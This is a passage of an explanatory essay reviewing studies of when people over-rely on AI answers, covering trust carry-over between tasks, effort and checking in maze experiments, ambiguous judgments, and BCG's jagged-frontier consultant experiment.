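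However, the evidence that better models do worse is weak. At 99%, all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392. With so much weight on wrong answers, the score almost entirely measures people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. The scores therefore imply that people gave every model a little over a 60% chance of getting those questions right, with only a percentage point or two between GPT-4 and Alpaca. Part of that gap could be chance, because the comparison used 500 random pairs of questions. GPT-4 still had the best score at 90%. Under a second scoring rule, it had the best score even at 95% and came last only at 99%.

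The score also doesn't count how many wrong answers a cautious user would accept. Someone who requires 99% confidence and gives a model a 60% chance of being right won't rely on its answer without checking it. The formula penalizes the 60% estimate as too optimistic, but the optimism does no harm if the person never relies on an unchecked answer.

There are further reasons not to apply the scores directly to today's users. The comparison used BERT's estimates of what people would believe. Those estimates were based on a survey whose participants judged an unnamed, hypothetical model, whereas someone using GPT-4 knows its reputation and has probably seen it answer many questions. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. The survey does support the more modest conclusion that people extend their trust from one question to another,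 and that this works less well when they are judging models than when they are judging people.

### A hard question, then an easy one

For the landlord, the most relevant results are cases where a model did well on something that looks hard and then failed at something related that looks easy. In one of them, Llama-2 (70B) correctly answered an economics question about how people divide extra income between spending and saving. Participants who saw this became more confident that it could also work out

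$$(-8 \times 1 \times -1 + -5) + (-2 - -3 + 1 \times -7)$$

In one case, the model gave the wrong answer to a question whose correct answer is −3. In another, it correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two short stories described something clearly wrong. One narrator had stabbed somebody, and the other had taken away a child's games as a punishment.

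People who judge AI by what humans find difficult already expect it to make few mistakes in simple arithmetic. The economics example suggests that they expect even fewer once the model has answered a harder question on a related subject. If this added confidence leads them to check less, a good answer to the harder question makes an arithmetic mistake more likely to go uncaught. But the researchers chose these pairs as illustrations, so the pairs don't show how often this happens. The effect also depends on people seeing a connection between the two subjects. A landlord who sees little connection between leases and sums may not trust a chatbot's addition any more after reading its legal analysis, but one who has watched it work out the tax on a rental property may.

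Errors on easy questions could be a useful warning when users notice them, since wrong answers change beliefs more often than right ones. The survey participants were told whether the first answer was right, but a chatbot user who accepts a wrong total will probably count it as another good answer. The error could then increase trust in the model when it should have reduced it.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that correct answers are better evidence of understanding in people than in models, because people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Someone who can define a haiku can almost certainly recognize one, because hardly anyone gets the definition right while misunderstanding the idea. A few well-chosen questions can therefore reveal whether a person understands a concept, and exams depend on this.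 The same questions would work for models only if models misunderstood concepts in the same ways as people.

Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met set conditions, and 40% of the time to edit an example as asked. It also misjudged whether an example fitted the concept about 27% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (Their paper reports this last result as 55%, on a scale where guessing counts as 100%.) GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognized that they didn't rhyme. If a person had written that explanation, a reader would have had good reason to trust them to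 write the poem too.

### Trust that carries over between tasks

Vafa and colleagues recorded one inference at a time, whereas Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 2026) followed 240 people through a series of tasks with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. The researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on planning a day's travel and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, in random order. On each trial they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, learned the correct answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

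People who ended one task with a 10-point higher opinion of the AI started the next with an opinion about 3 or 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, arguing that the tasks were unrelated and people should have started afresh. That standard seems too strict. Participants had reason to think that the same system was doing all three tasks, and good results on one task are usually some evidence that a system is competent at others. But that evidence can mislead, as it did here for anyone who moved from pictures to grammar. Thinking the AI more accurate also led participants to let it answer more often.

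Within each task, people's estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67% of the estimates hadn't changed after feedback. The rest moved about as far on average as Bayes' rule implies. This complicates the finding by Vafa and colleagues that most pairs of questions leave beliefs unchanged, because most estimates in the Biswas experiment stayed the same even though the feedback always concerned the task at hand and so was clearly relevant. An unchanged estimate might mean that someone saw no connection, or only that the change was too small to bother reporting.

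In MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* (2024), Rambachan suggests that people may get better at judging language models by using them more. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* provides some evidence against this, since participants with more experience of generative AI were no better at predicting its choices. But that experiment asked what AI would choose in economic decisions, and people may learn more from answers that are plainly right or wrong.

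Trusting a model too widely can also affect how much effort people put into each answer. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) use a mathematical model of a worker with limited time, who can either put more effort into each project or take on more of them. A more capable AI always improves the total results if the worker judges it correctly, but over some range it makes them worse if the worker overrates it and cuts back too far on effort.

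Suppose a chatbot gets 20% of its answers wrong, and its user checks them all and catches four errors in five. Uncaught errors make up 4% of the answers. A new version gets only 10% wrong, but it impresses the user so much that they stop checking, and uncaught errors rise to 10%. This could still be worthwhile if the errors do little harm, because the user no longer spends time checking.

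## The view that people check least when checking takes most effort

A landlord who doubts a chatbot's reading of a lease clause may still not check it, because that could take an afternoon with old court cases. Adding up six repair bills again takes a minute. If effort puts people off, most of the wrong answers they accept will be answers to hard questions, and they will tend to catch errors on easy ones. This is the reverse of the worry that people miss errors on tasks that look easy. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people check less when checking takes more effort, based on five experiments with 731 people.

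### Accepting costs the same every time

On this view, people given an AI's answer can either engage with the task, by doing it themselves or verifying the answer, or rely on the AI. Engaging takes more time and mental effort as the task gets harder. Relying takes no effort however hard the task is, but the answer may be wrong. People weigh the two options, mostly without noticing, and choose whichever seems more worthwhile. As tasks get harder, engaging becomes less attractive relative to relying, so more people rely on the AI.

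If this is right, people should accept fewer wrong answers when checking becomes easier or when a correct answer brings a larger reward. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people rarely use automatically suggested replies in important emails to their boss. They take this as a sign that overreliance is a choice.

The view began as an attempt to explain why users did not reject more wrong answers when the AI showed its reasoning. Researchers had hoped they would, but in many experiments explanations made no difference or made things worse. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations took too much work to check. In one of those experiments, people answered reading-comprehension questions, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its estimate by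 listing the calories in each ingredient, which were as hard to judge as the total.

### Mazes of three sizes

The researchers varied the effort by using 10×10 (easy), 25×25 (medium) and 50×50 (hard) mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which connected to the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored without help in pilot tests. Half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's choice of exit. The other half also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, that route went through a wall.

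Within each half, 85 people did a mix of easy and medium mazes and 85 others did only hard ones, which take longer. The first group did 30 test mazes, of which the AI got six wrong, and the second group did 15. Everyone practised first and learned which practice answers were right, but got no feedback during the test. They received $4 for about 20 minutes, with no bonus for correct answers.

The paper's tables give the results as differences estimated by a statistical model, not as percentages of wrong answers accepted:

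| Comparison | Difference in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Medium mazes compared with easy ones, no route shown | 3.97 higher | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Easy mazes: no route compared with route | 0.16 higher | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium mazes: no route compared with route | 0.92 higher | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard mazes: no route compared with route | 1.74 higher | 0.89 to 2.76 |

The figures appear to be log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong answer in a hard maze were about 5.7 times as high without the route as with it. For example, if people who saw the route had accepted 20% of the wrong answers, those who didn't would have accepted about 59%.

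When no route was shown, people accepted far more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones, and Vasconcelos and colleagues report that overreliance was highest on hard mazes. Showing the route reduced overreliance on hard mazes. It made no detectable difference on easy mazes, where people could find the exit almost as quickly as they could follow the route shown. The researchers had predicted a reduction on medium mazes, but the interval for the effect includes zero.

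*When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of this study, proposed that overreliance arises when checking an answer takes a lot of effort compared with doing the task by hand. That can't explain why overreliance rises from easy to medium mazes. Without a route, people can check an exit only by solving the maze, so at every size, checking takes about as much effort as doing the task. The later version explains the rise better because it compares the effort of checking an answer with the effort of accepting it.

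The simulated AI made the same proportion of errors at every maze size, much as ChatGPT did on Dreyfuss and Raux's school problems. Participants let more errors through on the harder mazes, the opposite of what would have happened if they had checked only the mazes that looked hard.

However, some participants may have accepted wrong answers for reasons other than skipping the check. The researchers kept an easy maze only if all six people who tested it had solved it, and kept a medium or hard one only if at least one had failed. So some participants probably tried to check a large maze, got lost and agreed with the AI. Someone guessing at random would also pick the AI's wrong exit a quarter of the time. The accepted wrong answers therefore include these cases as well as those in which people chose to save effort.

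### Changing the effort without changing the maze

The later studies are better evidence about effort, because they varied how much work checking took while keeping the mazes the same size. In the second study, 170 new participants saw the AI's route as a list of written directions ("left, left, up, right") beside the maze. The list contained the same information as the highlighted route, but following it took much more work. People with written directions accepted more wrong answers than people with highlighted routes, on both medium and hard mazes (estimates of 1.63 each, with intervals that exclude zero). They did no better than people who got no explanation.

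The third study made the AI's mistakes more obvious. On hard mazes, 16 people saw a highlighted route that stopped where it hit a wall, and 15 saw one that changed colour from there on. Nobody in the second group accepted a wrong answer, but the group was small, each person saw only a few wrong answers, and the researchers describe the study as exploratory. The colour change also made it almost explicit that the AI was wrong. A program can detect when a line crosses a wall, but it can't mark a misread court case unless it has already detected the mistake.

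In the fourth study, 114 people solved hard mazes, earning a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher (an estimated difference of 0.93, with an interval from 0.41 to 1.46). Because the AI was right about four times in five, catching and correcting every error would have earned them roughly ten cents more per maze at the higher rate and a fraction of a cent more at the lower. As before, highlighting the route reduced overreliance, by an estimated 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36), so making answers easier to check had a larger effect in this experiment than raising the bonus fiftyfold.

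The fifth study measured how much pay people would give up to save effort. Each of 76 people chose repeatedly between doing a maze without an explanation for 100 credits and doing it with one for less. The lower offer rose or fell after each choice until it settled near the point where the two options seemed equally good. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. The sums were very small, since 100 credits on medium mazes were worth ten cents, but people's preferences were in the direction the account predicts.

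In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than the task itself, and adds, "Maybe we need to build some." Whether such explanations would help people catch errors in tasks other than mazes remains a separate question. The second and third studies are the most useful here because they show that people accepted errors when the maze was large and its answer was also laborious to check, but that a large maze alone was not enough.

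### When more effort would not help

Anyone can check a maze given enough time, but Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, studied tasks that are hard in another way. Their 200 participants read short biographies and, with a suggestion from an AI, decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. All the biographies took about the same effort to read, but some clearly pointed to one profession and others could have fitted several.

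The researchers measured how hard each decision was by how far people disagreed about it when they had no AI to help them. If a share $a$ of them gave the most common answer, the difficulty was

$$d = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

Difficulty is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people choose the five professions equally often. A biography that everyone gets wrong in the same way therefore counts as easy. For the 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, difficulty ranged from 0.10, where 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where 47% did.

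In the fitted model, the odds of agreeing with a wrong suggestion were more than thirty times as high for the most difficult biography as for the easiest. Part of this increase was not due to the AI, since people working alone also chose the same wrong profession more often when a biography was ambiguous. But at every level of difficulty, people chose it more often when the AI suggested it.

So people accept more wrong answers on hard tasks even when those tasks take no more effort, and uncertainty alone seems to be enough to cause this. Someone who can't tell from a vague biography whether its subject is a professor or a psychologist has no firm opinion to compare with the AI's answer, and rereading the biography may not help. The landlord's lease question probably involves both effort and uncertainty, because the cases take hours to read and may still leave the answer open.

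The two kinds of difficulty also affect how much an explanation helps. Some of Zhang's participants saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. These highlights reduced agreement with wrong suggestions on easy biographies but stopped helping as the decisions got harder. The highlighted routes, by contrast, helped on hard mazes and not on easy ones. Anyone who follows a route can see if it goes through a wall, but a reader needs some idea of the right answer to judge whether the highlighted words should have influenced the AI. This reasoning is convincing, though the evidence for the pattern is modest. When Zhang and colleagues compared each group with people who had no AI, separately for easy, medium and hard biographies, the highlights made no significant difference to how far the AI had misled participants.

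Their participants also seemed unaware of the pattern. In an optional survey, 91 of them reported how much they had thought about the AI's suggestion, and their answers did not vary significantly with difficulty. This is compatible with the cost-benefit account, in which people weigh effort against reward without noticing, but doesn't support the idea of a deliberate strategy.

### More help taken on a harder search

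People can use more of an AI's suggestions on a harder task without checking them less. In *Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024), participants had up to ten minutes to search a map of a fictional city for social media posts about an epidemic. Once a participant had tagged three posts, an AI suggested ten more, and it updated its suggestions after each further tag. About 36% of the 2,000 posts were about illness in the easy version, and about 9% in the hard version. The analysis covered 392 people, including 85 who worked without AI.

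| | Easy search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of suggestions from which people took one up | 50% | 57% |
| Suggestions they tagged that were irrelevant | 1.45% | 2.97% |

People used the suggestions more in the hard search, even though the AI was less accurate there. Ha and colleagues interpret the second row as more overreliance on the harder task. But that row gives the share of accepted suggestions that were irrelevant, while the maze studies measured the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. With fewer relevant posts to find, the AI offered more irrelevant ones, so the figure could have doubled even if people had checked just as carefully.

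Checking also stayed easy when the search got harder. Relevant posts were rarer, but people could still judge each one by reading a few words, and the button for tagging a post was in the same pop-up as its full text. At least 97% of the suggestions people tagged were relevant. They seem to have used the AI more because it saved them from searching through so many irrelevant posts, which is a sensible use of it.

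The results on reported trust are more interesting for the disagreement with the projection view. The researchers expected participants to trust the AI more in the hard search, but participants said they trusted it less. The difference is tiny and only just significant, and the AI's lower accuracy may have caused it. Still, the group that reported less trust also used more of the AI's suggestions.

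### Less confidence in the answer and in the check

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus in three waves over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. For simple, difficult and complex problems, people said whether they could check if a solution was correct and how many of the AI's results they believed were right.

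| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Could check whether a solution is correct** | | | |
| Simple problems | 100% | 94% | 86% |
| Difficult problems | 86% | 91% | 68% |
| Complex problems | 65% | 73% | 59% |
| **Believed that all the AI's results were correct** | | | |
| Simple problems | 22% | 25% | 48% |
| Difficult problems | 16% | 22% | 36% |
| Complex problems | 5% | 18% | 5% |

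In every wave, participants were less confident on complex problems than on simple ones, both in the AI's answers and in their own ability to find its mistakes. The projection view predicts the lower confidence in the AI, and the cost-benefit account depends on the lower confidence in finding mistakes. But the samples are so small that one person changes a percentage by three to five points, the researchers ran no significance tests, and all of the answers are self-reports.

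The participants also attempted four mathematics problems, and their general doubts about AI seemed to disappear on the most complex one, which was to find the most profitable plan under several constraints. In the third wave, 94% of those who rated ChatGPT's solution thought it was correct and 80% thought they could prove it, yet only 11 of the 23 answers submitted (48%) were right. (A summary table in the same paper gives 13%, which doesn't match that count.) The comparison is loose, because some of the 23 answers came from people who hadn't used ChatGPT. Still, it suggests that someone can believe AI is unreliable on complex problems and be satisfied with a particular answer it gives.

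### What the mazes leave out

Mazes need no expertise, which made them convenient for the experiments but unlike most questions that people find hard. Participants had little to go on except the maze itself. For other tasks, the effort of checking depends on who is checking. A lawyer might see in seconds that a chatbot has misread a well-known case, while a landlord could read the judgment twice and miss the error. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, treat such intuitions, which may come from knowledge of a field or past experience, as an important factor in when people overrule an AI.

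Checking a maze without a route also means solving it, so a maze that is harder to solve is always harder to check. With a sudoku or a made-up citation, a harder task isn't always harder to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran into this problem when they first tried to test the idea with questions about Wikipedia articles, using one paragraph for the easy version and five for the hard one. They saw no large effect and stopped early, with far fewer participants than planned. They think five paragraphs were hardly more work than one because people could skim for the key words, and at least 17 of 57 participants in one hard condition mentioned skimming, scanning or searching. That explanation fits the view that people check less when checking takes more effort, but the clearest results still come from a task chosen after a more ordinary one, closer to what people ask chatbots, had failed to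 produce them.

Unlike the landlord, who has to choose which answer to check, participants had to answer every maze they were given. The researchers decided which mazes were hard, and participants with hard mazes saw no others. A large maze also looks as hard as it is, so these experiments can't show what happens with something like the bat-and-ball problem, which looks easy but often isn't. Apparent difficulty may matter more than actual difficulty. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Parkes in which people relied more on a decision aid when a task felt difficult, whatever its objective complexity.

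The first study also gave people little reason to check. They earned the same whether they were right or wrong, and accepting every AI answer would have made them right 80% of the time, nearly as often as people solving mazes alone. On the hard mazes, accepting every answer may even have been the better strategy. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues suggest that long series of similar trials might also make people complacent. The fourth maze study shows that people respond to money, but their response to 50 cents is a poor guide to how they would behave when a home or a diagnosis is at stake.

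Most uncaught errors can be on easy questions even if people accept a larger share of the wrong answers to hard ones. Suppose a chatbot gets a fifth of both easy and hard questions wrong, and people accept 20% of its wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of its wrong answers to hard ones. If they ask it 400 easy questions and 100 hard ones, they will accept 16 wrong answers to easy questions and 12 to hard ones.

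### Doubting an answer and accepting it anyway

The projection view and the cost-benefit account could both be true, because the first concerns what people expect of an AI and the second concerns what they do about it. People might expect more errors on hard tasks and still check those tasks less, if the effort of checking grows faster than their doubt as tasks get harder.

People might also accept a doubtful answer because they have nothing better. Someone who thinks a chatbot has a 65% chance of getting a hard question right, and who would have a 30% chance alone, should accept its answer if there is no practical way to check it. In this way, projection could lead people to rely more on AI for hard tasks. As problems got harder, Dreyfuss and Raux's participants lowered their expectations of ChatGPT less than their expectations of other people. ChatGPT therefore looked better relative to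 people on harder problems, even though participants were less sure it would get them right.

Another possibility is that people start checking the answers they doubt but give up when checking takes too much effort. For example, a landlord might start checking the legal analysis and stop partway through. A log of opened sources would then show more checking on the hard question, while a count of accepted errors would show more overreliance there. Either measure alone would support only one of the two views. To tell whether both are true of the same person, researchers would need to ask the person how likely each answer is to be wrong, record how long they spend checking it, and see whether they accept it.

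## The view that apparent difficulty does not show where AI fails

Checking the hardest-looking answers first makes sense only if those answers are the most likely to be wrong. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, argue that professionals can't count on this. They introduced the idea of a jagged frontier between tasks that people do better with AI and tasks that people do worse with it. Their illustration shows this frontier zigzagging across a line of tasks that seem equally difficult. Someone can therefore move from a task where AI helps to one where it doesn't without noticing.

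The article gives several reasons why the limits of what AI can do are hard to see. Language models have abilities that nobody deliberately built, and these change quickly. Developers offer little guidance on what the models do well, so users learn by trial and error. Wrong answers are often plausible. People's assumptions about computers can also mislead them. Many would expect a computer to be better at arithmetic than at coming up with ideas, but early chatbots were often better at coming up with ideas.

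The phrase caught on after a working paper introduced it in September 2023. In a 2025 interview that Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke of "artificial jagged intelligence" and mentioned models that get numbers wrong or miscount the letters in "strawberry". Those tasks look trivial, but the experiment behind the phrase used a much more demanding one.

### Two tasks for 758 consultants

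Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, ran the experiment in 2023 with 758 of its junior consultants. Of these, 385 developed an idea for a new shoe, and the other 373 advised a fictional company on which of its brands to invest in. BCG professionals designed both tasks to resemble the consultants' real work, and the researchers intended them to be similarly complex. The researchers tested and revised both tasks beforehand until GPT-4, then the most capable model available, could do the shoe task well but would struggle with the brand task.

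After a similar warm-up task without AI, each consultant worked in one of three conditions, assigned at random:

- no AI;
- GPT-4;
- GPT-4 after an overview of how to prompt it, with videos and written examples.

The consultants had good reason to try hard. Taking part counted towards their annual bonuses, and BCG told managers which consultants had finished in the top fifth. Participants in the maze experiments, by comparison, could earn at most 50 cents extra for a right answer.

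### The brand case

Consultants on the brand task received a spreadsheet of each brand's financial results and notes from interviews with people inside the company. They had up to an hour to write a memo to the chief executive that named the brand with the most potential for growth and suggested ways to improve it. The spreadsheet was designed to look complete, but anyone who relied on it alone would reach the wrong conclusion, because the interviews contained subtle but clear details that changed how to interpret the numbers.

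As an invented example of such a trap, suppose one brand's sales have grown fastest, but a shop manager mentions that most of the growth came from selling off old stock at a loss. Anyone who ranks the brands by growth will pick that one unless they connect the manager's remark to the sales figures.

*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) reports that GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the insight in the interviews. The researchers expected it to fail even with the interview notes in the prompt, so the problem was not missing information. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own account of the experiment, explains that language models were more prone to error when they had to weigh nuanced interviews and figures together. Consultants could still find the answer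 by using their own judgment or by prompting GPT-4 to think the problem through more carefully.

| | No AI (129 people) | GPT-4 (119) | GPT-4 and overview (125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Mean time | 2,260 seconds | 1,853 seconds | 1,571 seconds |
| Coherence of the memo (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Taken together, the two groups with GPT-4 chose the right brand 65% of the time, 19 percentage points less often than the group without it. BCG reports this gap as 23% because it measures the drop relative to the 84.5% success rate of the group without GPT-4. Wrong recommendations more than doubled, from about 16% to 35%. Skill gave only partial protection, since Candelon and colleagues report that even the consultants who had done best on the warm-up task did 17% worse on the brand case with GPT-4 than without it.

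These figures don't show how many people accepted a wrong answer from GPT-4. Some consultants would have chosen the wrong brand anyway, as 20 of the 129 without AI did, and others may have got the right answer from GPT-4 with better prompts. But the task was designed so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong, so most of the 65% who chose the right brand must have corrected that answer, prompted GPT-4 further or made the decision themselves.

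Lack of time doesn't explain the errors. The consultants had an hour, and BCG doesn't normally reward people for finishing early, but those with GPT-4 stopped after less than half an hour on average. They could have used the remaining time to reread the interviews. The shorter sessions don't prove that they checked less, since much of the time they saved was probably writing time.

### Wrong memos that read well

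BCG consultants and business students rated how coherent and persuasive each memo was, without knowing which brand was right. They gave higher ratings to memos written with GPT-4, whether or not the recommendation was correct. The approximate averages below for the GPT-4 groups come from adding the estimated effect of GPT-4 to the average without it:

| Recommendation | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
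|---|---|---|---|
| Right brand | 5.95 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Wrong brand | 5.33 | 7.1 | 6.8 |

Among memos written without AI, the right ones read slightly better than the wrong ones, so good writing was at least a weak sign of a right answer. But the wrong memos written with GPT-4 read better than the right memos written without it. Only 105 memos named the wrong brand, so the differences between right and wrong memos within each column could be chance, though the benefit from GPT-4 is clearer.

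This is a problem for anyone who reviews other people's work. A manager who has time to check only a few of these memos can't choose them by difficulty, because they all answer the same question. If the manager picks the worst-written ones, most will probably come from people who worked without AI, who were right most often. To find the mistake in a well-written memo, the manager would have to go back to the interviews, and a persuasive argument gives little reason to do that.

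The consultants had the same difficulty with GPT-4's answers. In informal conversations, many said they found its reasons very convincing. Candelon and colleagues point out that GPT-4 generated those reasons after making its recommendation, so the reasons had not led to the recommendation.

The ratings don't prove that managers would have accepted the incorrect memos. The raters' task was to judge how well argued each memo was, and a manager about to spend company money on the advice might read it more sceptically.

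### When copying was the better policy

The consultants on the shoe task answered up to 18 questions, from listing ideas for a shoe to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed about 12% more questions, worked about 25% faster and received quality ratings about 32% higher than those without it. Consultants who had scored in the lower half on the warm-up task gained the most.

Editing GPT-4's work seemed to make it worse. Consultants ranked about 17 percentile points lower for every 10% their answers differed from GPT-4's draft. This is only a correlation, and consultants who got poor drafts may have had more to change. Candelon and colleagues still advise people to treat AI output on tasks like this as "a plausible final draft", check it against their firm's rules, and otherwise mostly leave it alone.

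A consultant who copied GPT-4's answers almost unchanged would therefore have done well on the shoe task and badly on the brand task. Candelon and colleagues conclude that people seem to mistrust AI where it could help them most and to trust it too much where it isn't competent. The experiment doesn't show that any one consultant made both mistakes, because different people did the two tasks.

### Why the overview may have made things worse

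Consultants who had the overview chose the right brand about 11 percentage points less often than those who used GPT-4 without it. This is surprising, because Candelon and colleagues say that the half-hour session covered the pitfalls of using GPT-4 for problem-solving and included an example of its reasoning going wrong and a warning against relying on it heavily for such tasks. The consultants then practised with GPT-4 on the warm-up case they had just finished.

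The overview did not remove the harm, since both groups with GPT-4 did significantly worse than the group without GPT-4. The experiment doesn't firmly show that the overview added to the harm, because the gap between the two GPT-4 groups is significant only at the 10% level. A rough 95% interval for that gap runs from 1 point better with the overview to 22 points worse. People who had the overview finished almost five minutes sooner than the others with GPT-4, and this difference is significant at the 5% level.

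Candelon and colleagues wonder whether the training made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4, but they don't present this as a finding. Alternatively, because the session taught people how to get more out of GPT-4, they may have given it more of the work despite the warning. Better prompts may also have made the wrong answer more persuasive. And if the practice case went well, the consultants may have trusted GPT-4 on the next one too, as Vafa and colleagues would predict.

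The simplest version of the jagged-frontier view doesn't easily explain why the warning failed. If consultants made mistakes only because they couldn't tell that the brand case was beyond GPT-4, telling them that GPT-4 was unreliable on problems like this should have helped. But such a warning doesn't show where the mistake is. To find it, the consultants had to read the interviews closely and compare them with the spreadsheet, which was most of the work that GPT-4 had seemed to save them. The result therefore also fits the view that people check less when checking takes more effort.

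### How the consultants worked with GPT-4

A follow-up study looked at how the 244 consultants with GPT-4 had used it on the brand case. Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, describes three approaches:

| Researchers' name | Share of consultants | How they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Worked with GPT-4 at every stage, sometimes taking its advice and sometimes pushing back |
| Self-automators | 27% | Handed over almost the whole task |
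| Centaurs | 14% | Kept control of the analysis and used GPT-4 for specific questions |

The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI* gives an example of the third approach. One consultant asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. Among the self-automators, 44% submitted GPT-4's output unchanged, and the rest made only superficial edits.

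Centaurs were the most accurate. In Fortune (2026), the researchers credit them with using their own judgment to evaluate GPT-4's output, so that its confident mistakes didn't mislead them. But the consultants chose their own approach, and the centaurs may simply have been better analysts. Still, someone who has already worked out an answer doesn't need to guess whether the task is beyond the model, and can compare that answer with the model's if they ask for one. The drawback is that they have to do most of the work themselves.

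Carelessness can't explain all the errors. About 66 people (27%) handed the task over to GPT-4, but 85 people with GPT-4 chose the wrong brand. Even if all 66 were wrong, at least 19 others made the same mistake after taking a more active part. Some of them may have questioned GPT-4 and been persuaded by its answers, a danger MIT Sloan describes in its account of related research.

Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that the consultants were also highly motivated and knew their work was being studied. Lifshitz said many other workplaces have far more people who copy information into AI, change the result slightly and pass it on.

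### What one chosen task can show

The experiment used a brand case that the researchers chose because GPT-4 got it wrong. It shows that such tasks exist and that skilled people with a strong incentive can do worse on them when they have AI. Because the case was selected this way, the result can't show how common such tasks are. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single task of this kind is a limitation. To decide how much checking to do, a firm would need to count how often the model failed on a sample of its ordinary work.

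The claim that the two tasks were equally hard is also open to doubt, because it relies on the judgment of the people who designed them, not on ratings from the consultants. The usual measure of human difficulty, the share of people who fail a task, can't be used to compare the two. About 16% of consultants got the brand case wrong without AI, which gives it a difficulty of 0.16 for that group, but the shoe task had no right answers and so has no failure rate.

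By that measure, the brand case was human-easy for consultants, but it hardly looked easy. Consultants without AI spent about 38 minutes on it, and the researchers had adapted it from the kind of case BCG uses to select job applicants. Someone who checked only hard-looking work would probably have checked this memo. The experiment is therefore not an example of an error missed because the task looked easy. Miscounting the letters in "strawberry" is a much better example.

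The tasks also differed in kind, since the shoe task mostly involved ideas and persuasive writing, while the brand task required a decision based on conflicting evidence. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that earlier research had found larger gains from AI in creating content than in making decisions. AI's different effects on the two tasks might come from this and have little to do with an irregular frontier. If so, the kind of task is a better guide than its difficulty, because users can usually tell whether they are asking for ideas or for a decision.

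The researchers also graded the two tasks differently, the shoe task for quality and the brand task mainly for correctness. GPT-4 raised ratings of how well the brand memos argued their case by 18% to 25%, so it would have appeared to help there too if they had graded only that. Whether a memo falls inside the frontier therefore depends on whether it is judged as writing or as advice.

There is a further gap between a jagged frontier and the claim that difficulty is useless as a guide. For the frontier to be jagged, a model only has to succeed at one task and fail at another that seems equally hard. For perceived difficulty, $d$, to be no guide at all, the chance of failure must be the same at every level:

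$$P(\text{model fails} \mid d) = P(\text{model fails}) \quad \text{for all } d$$

A model that failed 2% of easy-looking tasks and 20% of hard-looking ones would have a jagged frontier, because it would succeed and fail at both levels. But a user who checked 100 answers of each kind could expect to find two errors among the easy-looking ones and 20 among the hard-looking ones. The BCG experiment used only two tasks, so it can't rule out this pattern. ChatGPT 3.5's even spread of errors on school mathematics is much better evidence for the stronger claim that apparent difficulty doesn't show where AI fails, but it covers only one old model and one subject.

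The BCG experiment did not measure checking either. The researchers recorded whether each recommendation was right, how long it took and how well it read. They also logged what people typed to GPT-4, but those logs would not show a consultant rereading the interviews. A wrong recommendation could come from someone who never checked GPT-4's answer or from someone who checked it and missed the problem.

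### Tasks that a model can't do alone

Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the frontier to describe both what AI can do and whether people do better with it, but a task can be beyond a model's ability without the model making people worse at it. If users reliably caught a model's mistakes, a wrong first answer would take up a little of their time but wouldn't lower their accuracy. Whether AI harms performance on a task therefore depends partly on how well people check its output.

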